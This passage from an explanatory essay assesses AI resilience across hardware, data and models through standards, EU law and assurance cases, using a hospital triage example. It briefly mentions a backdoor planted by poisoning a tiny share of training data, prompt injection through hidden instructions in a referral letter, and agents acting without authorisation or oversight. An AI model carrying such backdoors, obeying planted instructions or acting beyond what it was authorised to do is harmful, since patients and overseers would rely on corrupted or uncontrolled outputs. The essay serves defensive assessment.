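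The testbed also draws on little real data. Zeng and colleagues altered 95 real samples to create more, and took the "true" labels for the simulated machines from five slightly changed copies of a model. The experiment is good evidence that researchers can vary faults in all three layers together, but it doesn't establish how often such faults occur in a factory, let alone in a hospital.

### Ratings without a measuring procedure

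Ratings are quicker than experiments. The best-known proposal comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Spleiss (2024), in *AI Resilience*, borrowed from psychology and biology to define three abilities:

- Resistance is the ability to keep up a required minimum of performance under intrusion, manipulation or misuse.
- Resilience, in a narrower sense than usual, is the ability to get back to that minimum after an incident, and covers the time and means needed.
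- Plasticity is lasting change after stress, which may leave the system broken or better than before.

A system's score could be written as 16:5-8-3, where 16 is the sum of 5 for resistance, 8 for recovery and 3 for plasticity. Showing the parts is more useful than giving only the total, because someone who needs a system to withstand attacks can see that this one scores 8 for recovery but only 5 for resistance.

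The paper proposes a score "from 0 to 10", which can't apply to a total of 16, so presumably each ability gets up to 10 points and the total goes up to 30. More importantly, the paper gives no measuring procedure. Two assessors could give the triage model a 5 and an 8 for resistance, and nothing in the paper would settle who was right. A sum, like an average, also lets high scores offset a very low one. Scores of 0, 8 and 8 also total 16, but a system with no resistance might never stay up long enough to benefit from quick recovery.

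In a later article, *AI Resilience & Diversity* (2024), Spleiss explains that a system can recover only while the severity and frequency of incidents stay below a combined threshold. For example, if each incident takes ten hours from the first drop in performance to full recovery, one incident a week leaves 158 hours of normal performance, but with an incident every eight hours the performance curve never returns to 100. A single grade for recovery is therefore incomplete unless it comes with the severity and frequency of incidents that the assessor assumed.

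Spleiss also argues for diversity, since systems that all follow the same standard may share the same weakness. She would standardise the interfaces between systems and let each organisation choose its own solution behind them. The Alliance hopes the three-part score will help customers combine systems with different strengths. But two products with scores of 16:5-8-3 and 16:8-3-5 could run the same model on the same cloud, so the score should not serve as evidence of diversity.

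*AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) rates confidence in a system's security rather than the system's ability to resist attack. Assessors first define what the system must achieve and which components they will examine, then check those requirements with security tests, threat analysis and audits. They assign a level from basic, when significant risks remain, to high, when controls are strong and little risk is left. This suits security better than a grade based on test results alone, because a system can withstand every test and still deserve little confidence if there were few tests.

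The scheme has separate metrics for security requirements, ethical requirements, and threats and vulnerabilities, but it gives no formula for calculating or combining them. If the hospital meets nine of ten requirements but fails the one that limits who can edit the training records, a simple count would give it 90 percent, even though anyone in the building could poison the next model. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is conceptual and that nobody has validated it in practice.

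### Counting failures

Reliability engineers prefer to count failures because a count depends less on the assessor's judgment. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI system into data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people. It uses "reliability" for preventing failures before a system goes into service and "resilience" for dealing with them afterwards. Its measures include the failure rate and the mean time between failures, which it applies to a real service using status data from platforms such as OpenAI's.

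Status data is public and covers long periods, but it mostly records interruptions. Suppose a service has three outages in 90 days, lasting six hours in total. The mean time between failures is (2,160 − 6) / 3 = 718 hours, and the service is up 99.7 percent of the time. If the model flattered its users on four of those days, neither number would change, because it still answered every request. Such records tend to include failures of hardware and software but often omit failures of data and of the model's behaviour.

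Mishra and colleagues also point out that AI systems age differently from machines. A new version is meant to be better than the one it replaces, so a repair can improve the system instead of just restoring it. Distribution shift can also make a model worse quickly, without any wear. A mean time between failures that covers several versions and years may not describe any system the hospital can use.

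Reliability may be better measured over a number of uses than over a number of days, as Hong and colleagues suggest. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) adds that time may mean little for generative systems, which researchers usually judge by the accuracy of their output. The triage model's 0.95 chance of a good year applies to a certain number of patients. If twice as many come and each carries the same independent risk, the chance drops to 0.95², or about 0.90, even though the model hasn't changed.

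Data from self-driving cars show how much the unit and the assumption of independence matter. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (occasions when a car left autonomous mode) from two years of public road tests by four companies in California. They divided the number of disengagements by the miles driven, because a company that drives more tends to have more of them. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2 percent a month.

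If disengagements were independent, the variance of their monthly counts would follow from the average. Waymo's variance was about twice that prediction and Pony AI's was three times, which means that disengagements came in clusters. After Pan and colleagues allowed for the clusters, the uncertainty in Waymo's trend grew from 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points a month, so a 2 percent improvement could easily have been chance. The rates of Cruise and Pony AI still fell. The same correction would apply to a hospital triage desk where bad scores arrive in bursts after each update, although triage differs from driving and disengagements are not crashes.

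A count of failures also gives a late score and a death equal weight unless it includes severity. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. By this formula, a 10 percent chance of harming one patient and a 0.1 percent chance of harming 100 both come to 0.1, but most people would want the second risk reported separately. Pan and colleagues warn that AI agents tend to have many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones, which is when an average is least informative.

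Their review is the most complete of these frameworks, and it also puts the division into hardware, data and model in perspective. They sort failures into four levels:

| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Component | The model makes a wrong prediction. |
| Operational loop | An agent keeps retrying without limit or skips a check. |
| Conduct | An agent does something nobody authorised. |
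| Network and governance | Several agents repeat one another's mistake, or nobody oversees them. |

Hardware, training data and the model's predictions all belong mainly to the component level. For the triage model, which only returns a score, that level covers most of what can go wrong inside the system. But if an agent that books appointments and sends letters received excellent grades in all three areas, most of the table would still be unexamined.

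The hospital also can't assume that a more capable model will be more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that many measures of reliability improved only slightly in newer and more accurate models. Reliability improved more in a simulated setting with fixed tools than on open-ended tasks. The paper appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models, but higher accuracy still isn't evidence of faster recovery or steadier behaviour.

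### A nine-cell profile

It is more informative to grade each part separately on each of the Alliance's three abilities. The profile below is an illustration, not a published or tested method. It uses a fixed scale so that grades don't depend on the grader's taste: 0 if nobody has done anything, 1 if there is a written plan, 2 if staff have carried out the plan once, and 3 if they repeat it regularly and record the result.

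| | Resist | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | 3: Staff test both accelerators weekly, with error correction on. | 3: A spare takes over within ten minutes in a monthly drill. | 2: After a chip failed last year, engineers added its faulty calculation to the weekly tests. |
| **Training data** | 2: Doctors checked 3,000 random records last year. | 1: Monthly copies exist, but nobody has retrained a model from one. | 0: Nobody collects records of new kinds of patients. |
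| **Trained model** | 2: Outside testers tried to mislead the model before launch. | 3: Staff restore an earlier signed version every quarter, in under an hour. | 1: Doctors plan to review cases in which a nurse overruled the score. |

In the Alliance's notation, the hospital gets 17:7-7-3 out of a possible 27. The 7 for recovery is the sum of 3, 1 and 3, so it hides the low score of the part that takes longest to repair. Adding up the rows instead gives 8 for hardware, 3 for data and 6 for the model, which shows that the data is weak but not that the model scores poorly on learning from mistakes. The individual cells show both problems and help identify what to do next. Retraining once from a monthly copy would raise a 1 to a 2 and, more usefully, would show whether the copies are complete.

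The grades measure how much practice the hospital has had, not how well it performs. If the monthly drill showed that the spare takes six hours to start, the grade would still be 3, so the cell has to keep the start-up time as well as the grade. Sums of the grades are rough, because the step from 0 to 1 may be worth much more for data than for hardware. The nine separate grades also don't show that a thief with the password to the hospital's cloud account might reach the spare server, the monthly copies and the stored models together.

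A filled-in table also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, tool or workflow and repeating the affected tests, because the old evidence may no longer be valid. If the hospital installs a new version of the model, the grade for the outside test drops back to 1 until somebody repeats the test.

### Whether an attack has a probability

The yearly probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.95 cover attacks as well as accidents, but it is disputed whether an attacker's success can have a probability.

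The case against is that such numbers are hard to estimate for attacks. Engineers can estimate how often a chip wears out because thousands of similar chips wear out in similar ways. But an attacker adapts, and may turn to the model if the hospital protects its records. Past rates can also suddenly become useless, as they did for graphics cards with error correction when GPUThor appeared. Successful attacks may go unnoticed too, so the record probably makes the hospital look safer than it is.

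A small calculation shows how the attacker's choice affects the combination rules. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of success through the hardware, 10 percent through the data and 5 percent through the model, and the hospital then improves its data security, cutting the 10 percent chance to 2 percent.

| Attacker | Chance of success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one part at random | 5.3% | 2.7% |
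| Knows the chances and picks the weakest part | 10% | 5% |
| Tries all three independently | 15.4% | 7.8% |

The right measure of resilience is the lowest of the three figures if the attacker knows which part is weakest and has only one attempt, and the product of the three if the attacker can try every part. The average is right only if the attacker picks a part at random. Even if all three figures were exact, the hospital would still have to guess which kind of attacker it faces.

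The argument for using probabilities is that the hospital has to decide what to protect anyway. If it spends 100,000 dollars on guarding its records and nothing on guarding its accelerators, it has acted as if one attack were more likely or more harmful than the other. Writing the probability down lets colleagues criticise it. On this view, a probability doesn't need a long record of similar events, because it can express how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know. Standard practice follows this view. Shukla and colleagues include methods that rank threats by likelihood and impact, and the risk formula of Pan and colleagues includes the probability of a violation, whether or not an attacker caused it.

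Some of these chances can also be measured as ordinary frequencies, such as the success rates of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6. These rates apply to one model, one set of tasks and one kind of attacker, and they don't measure how likely anyone is to attack the hospital.

It therefore seems best to split the number in two. Tests can estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, given a stated attacker and number of attempts. The chance that such an attacker turns up is a judgement, and a range conveys its uncertainty better than a single figure. If testers succeed in 20 percent of attacks and the yearly chance of a serious attempt is somewhere between 1 and 50 percent, the yearly risk is between 0.2 and 10 percent. That range is too wide to multiply by a chip's failure rate. It is still useful, because halving the testers' success rate halves the risk, however likely an attempt is.

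Pan and colleagues' approach to reliability fits this split, since they count a claim as meaningful only for stated operating conditions, and they include hostile conditions among them. The hospital could therefore report a yearly failure rate for accidents, with the number of patients it covers, and separately a sentence such as "outside testers who knew our filters succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts." Keeping the two results separate would show a director which one an attacker could change.

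## What standards and laws ask of each part

Official documents mostly cover hardware, training data and trained models separately, and they require the most exact evidence for hardware. Standards limit how many dangerous failures a car's electronics may have in a billion hours, but they set no similar limit for the model that recognises pedestrians. The carmaker therefore has to use tests and records to argue that the model is safe enough.

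### Failure rates for car electronics

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. It ranks risks in four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A (lowest) to D (highest). *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) gives airbags and antilock brakes as examples of level D, and brake lights and active suspension as examples of lower levels.

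The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) lists the standard's targets for random hardware failures:

| Level | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Single faults avoided or covered | Hidden faults avoided or covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at most 100 | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| ASIL C | at most 100 | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| ASIL D | at most 10 | at least 99% | at least 90% |

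A single fault can cause harm by itself, but a hidden fault, like a dead battery in a smoke alarm, does no harm until something else goes wrong.

Suppose a million chips run day and night for a year at the limit for level D:

1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × 10 / 1,000,000,000 = 87.6

That is about 88 dangerous failures. If the chips sit in cars that people drive for an hour a day, the number falls below four. Llama 3's training gives a rough idea of how strict this target is. It stopped unexpectedly about once every 50,000 GPU-hours, or 20,000 times per billion GPU-hours. The comparison is inexact because most of those stops were harmless, and ISO 26262 counts only failures that defeat a safety goal.

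A carmaker has to meet both the coverage percentages and the limit on the failure rate. If a chip has 2,000 potentially dangerous faults per billion hours and its safety mechanisms cover 99 percent of them, 20 per billion hours remain uncovered. The chip meets the coverage requirement for single faults but has twice the permitted failure rate.

The parts of a system also share one limit on failures. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit that uses 3 of the 10 failures per billion hours permitted at level D, leaving 7 for everything else. The Ethos-U55 study allocates the limit by chip area, so its small AI accelerator may have only 0.12 to 0.27 failures per billion hours, depending on the version.

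These numbers are based on the assumption that failure rates stay constant throughout a part's working life. *SISSA* (2024) instead models failure rates that change with age and mileage. According to the 2018 paper, automated vehicles need such powerful hardware that many of the standard's detailed analyses become very burdensome or even impossible.

The hardware targets also don't cover how well the electronics do their job when nothing is broken. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, deliberately excludes this "nominal performance" from the hardware part of the standard. A camera system with fault-free chips could miss every cyclist at dusk and still meet all the targets in the table.

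### Why a trained model has no such number

Missing cyclists at dusk would be a systematic failure, meaning one caused by the design rather than by wear or chance. *SISSA* notes that such failures are hard to quantify with probabilities under ISO 26262. For ordinary software, the standard therefore prescribes methods instead of a failure rate. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), software at level C should degrade gracefully after an error, and software at level D also needs an independent program running in parallel.

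Such methods suit software that follows a specification. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) explains why learned models are harder to assess. Engineers use these models mostly where no scientific theory links inputs to outputs, so they have no theory to check the model against. Adding more ordinary examples to the training data can also make a model worse at handling rare but important cases. A model that keeps learning in use also drifts away from the tested version. Some safety standards forbid AI altogether.

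*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in mass-produced vehicles. ISO left out detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Each project must build its own argument for safety. The document covers danger from random hardware errors, systematic errors, and "output insufficiencies", which are bad results from a system in which nothing has broken. A separate chapter covers training data, from safety analysis through to maintenance. In February 2026 ISO marked the document for revision.

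A project can still set its own numerical limit on failures. A webinar by Jama Software (2025), which sells tools for managing requirements, gives the example of a network that must not miss a nearby pedestrian twice in a row in 100 million hours. This limit equals ten failures per billion hours, the same as the limit for chips at level D.

Whether a network meets that requirement depends on both its error rate and how likely one error is to follow another. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, a pedestrian is always nearby, and the network misses one image in two million. If the misses are independent, two in a row happen about once in 111 million hours. But a dark coat that causes a miss in one image will probably cause another in the next. If half of all misses are followed by another, two in a row happen about once every 111 hours.

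Test drives can hardly show that a network meets the requirement. By the rule for random samples, 95 percent confidence requires about 300 million hours of driving without a double miss. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and the count would restart with every update to the model. Chip designers have an easier task because they can combine test and field data from many similar parts into an estimate for a new one.

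### Guidance on data and names for attacks

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* together with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers the risks of suppliers delivering bad data, attackers altering data, and drift, in which new data gradually stops resembling the old. The agencies recommend recording where data comes from, checking hashes whenever data moves, signing every authorised revision, encrypting the files, limiting access, and repeating the risk assessment throughout the system's life.

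Signed revisions would show if somebody changed a hospital record after doctors approved it, but a record that was false from the start would still carry a valid signature.

The guidance sets no limit on the share of training data that may be poisoned, and a percentage would probably be a poor limit. In the 250-document study, poisoning 0.00016 percent of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in the largest model, so even a limit of 0.001 percent would have allowed the attack.

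For attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a common vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), with the number AI 100-2. It treats predictive models, such as one that returns an urgency score, separately from generative ones, such as one that writes letters. The hospital examples in the table are illustrations:

| NIST's class | Kind of model | At the hospital |
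|---|---|---|
| Evasion | predictive | A patient shades his answers to get a higher score. |
| Poisoning | both | Someone plants web pages that call chest pain harmless. |
| Privacy attacks | both | A stranger gets the model to reveal a patient's address. |
| Direct prompting | generative | A user talks the model into ignoring its rules. |
| Indirect prompt injection | generative | A referral letter contains hidden instructions. |

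NIST also describes attackers by their goals, what they can control and how much they know about the model. This makes test results easier to compare, since a success rate means little without a description of the attacker. NIST has no separate class for attacks on chips, although attackers can achieve several of the same goals by flipping a bit.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties. Its strictest rules apply to a list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. A hospital that trains a triage model for its own use would also be a provider.

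Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The provider must document where the data came from and how people labelled it, and look for biases and gaps. Records from a children's clinic would plainly fail these requirements if the system were meant for a hospital that treats adults. Other cases are less clear because the article sets no maximum error rate. For example, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of 3.3 percent of labels were wrong in widely used test sets, and the article doesn't settle whether that would be acceptable.

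Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must withstand faults as far as possible, for example through backups. Where appropriate, security measures must address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and exploitation of the model's flaws.

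These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report incidents, and protect both the models and their physical infrastructure against intruders. The article sets no limit on how often an accelerator may calculate wrongly.

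Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, they must set measurable risk limits before deciding on a release and have outside evaluators test the model unless an exemption applies. They must also state which attackers their security should stop, similar to how RAND defines its levels. Each company chooses its own risk limits, so they could be too generous from the start, but setting them in advance prevents the company from lowering its standards as a release date approaches.

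The security commitment exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. This makes sense if the commitment's only purpose is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. But a hospital that depends on the exempt model is less well served, because an intruder could still alter the provider's copy.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must still meet their duties under the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed all of the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

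### A list of risks from defence

The European Defence Agency's risk analysis lists failures of hardware, data and models together. For each risk, it describes the damage, names qualities to measure and suggests countermeasures. For example, it recommends addressing unrepresentative data by collecting images in different light and weather, filling gaps with artificial data, and detecting unfamiliar inputs once the system is in use.

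The entry on hardware shows the weakness of such a list. The agency warns that faulty equipment can repeat, delay or corrupt data, and recommends redundant hardware and extra software checks. But the qualities it says to measure are maintainability and availability, and an accelerator could do well on both while giving wrong multiplication results without reporting an error.

The agency sets no thresholds. It sensibly cautions that loose limits can make a system unsafe, overly strict ones can make it inefficient, and the right limit depends on the use. For example, missing an object in a single image may not matter if the image is one frame of a video, but it does if the image is the only photograph. The list also includes a risk outside the hardware, data and model, which is that people lose skills they no longer practise. Nurses who haven't used the paper scheme for years, for instance,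 will be slow with it when the model stops working.

A companion document from the European Defence Agency spreads the checks over ten stages, from the first idea to monitoring during use, with a review at the end of each. It criticises the practice of developing models separately from the larger systems they will join.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is meant to combine the separate checks. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each backed by tests, records or analysis.

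*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) contains 135 pages of templates written for a British defence laboratory. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) builds an example argument for a model that detects objects on the road, though it doesn't cover every requirement. *Annexe 5*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, introduces this method of argument.

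For the hospital, the main claim could be that the triage system, as staff use it at the front desk, does not expose any patient to unacceptable risk. The sketch below is an illustration.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The accelerators compute each score correctly or raise an alarm. | weekly tests, error logs, the same patients scored on two machines | A fault may appear only when the chip is hot. |
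| Training data | The records are accurate, match today's patients, and nobody has tampered with them. | 3,000 random records that doctors checked, signed copies | The heart clinic closed after the last record. |
| Trained model | The scores are good enough for every group of patients, and hard to manipulate. | results for patients who walk in, attacks by outside testers | 12 of 200 attacks succeeded. |
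| Interaction | No fault in one part defeats the safeguards of another, and staff catch bad scores. | drills with blank scores, a power cut and a false record | One password opens the spare server and the stored models. |

The last column lists doubts that Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters, which whoever makes the case must refute or openly accept. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers of assurance, and listing doubts makes it harder to collect only welcome evidence. The hospital can answer the doubt about the clinic by adding new records. It can't refute the 12 successful attacks, so it must improve the model, accept the risk, or add a safeguard.

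Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, because testing a learned model from the outside gives very low confidence in it. A guard is a simpler component that checks the model's behaviour, and engineers can verify it much more thoroughly. At the hospital, a short program could send every patient who reports chest pain to a nurse, whatever the score.

They also separate measurements from the conclusions people want to draw from them. For example, doctors might check 3,000 records and find no errors. The conclusion that the labels are good enough follows only if the doctors chose the records at random and an error rate below one in a thousand is harmless.

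In the strict form of the method, the smaller claims must together guarantee the main one. The hospital's four branches don't guarantee it, because none covers the program that displays the queue. A reviewer should reject the case unless someone adds a branch for that software.

Confidence that every claim is true also falls as the number of claims grows. If the hospital is 95 percent confident in each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false is 18.5 percent when the doubts are independent, and can reach 20 percent when they are not. To be 95 percent confident in all four together, it would need to be 98.75 percent confident in each.

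### Where the documents leave gaps

None of these documents sets a permitted rate of silent errors for the accelerators that train a model. ISO 26262 sets failure rates for electronics in the vehicle, but a carmaker trains its model in a data centre. If a chip there doubled the result of every multiplication, the model would have wrong weights, and the chips in the car would then process those weights correctly.

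Risks can also go unchecked when different groups assess security and safety. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes both inspections. Security testers look for familiar software flaws, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, but neither group checks whether somebody could manipulate the camera's input to make the robot move dangerously. The groups also use different terms, with the security testers referring to threats and the safety board to hazards. An assurance case can expose the gap, but only if the people writing it think to include a branch that covers it.

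Most of the documents also don't set an acceptable level of risk. Kapusta and colleagues leave this to each organisation, and the Code of Practice leaves it to each provider. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a social and political question, because the people who bear a risk are often not the ones who benefit. They report a judgement that deaths from autonomous vehicles are a hundred times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. Engineers can't derive such a factor from tests, so someone with the authority to decide has to set it.

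### Whether compliance replaces measurement

Critics complain that rules like these produce paperwork instead of knowledge. The hospital could file a data report, a security policy and a backup plan, and still not know how many heart attack patients wait too long. The complaint is strongest where a rule requires an "appropriate" level without a number, because staff who need to pass an audit have a reason to choose a test that the model will pass.

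Defenders of the rules can answer that some failures are too rare to measure before a release. Test drives with a thousand cars would take 34 years, so the only evidence available before then is how carefully people built and checked the system. Measurement also depends on paperwork, because without a record of which version ran on which day, the hospital couldn't tell which model had produced a bad score. Numbers can also mislead, as the scores on SWE-bench Verified did.

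Careful procedures have kept aircraft software very reliable, which partly supports this answer. But engineers can check aircraft software against a specification, and no complete specification exists for what counts as "urgent". Good procedures are therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a learned model than for an autopilot.

The defence also fails for errors common enough to measure by sampling. If the triage model is wrong about one patient in 20, doctors who review 1,000 randomly chosen cases will find about 50 errors, which puts the true rate between roughly 3.6 and 6.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. At five minutes a case, the review takes about 83 hours. Article 15 won't require providers to state the accuracy of their triage systems until December 2027, but a hospital buying such a system can ask for this count now, broken down by patient group, before it reads the rest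 of the file.
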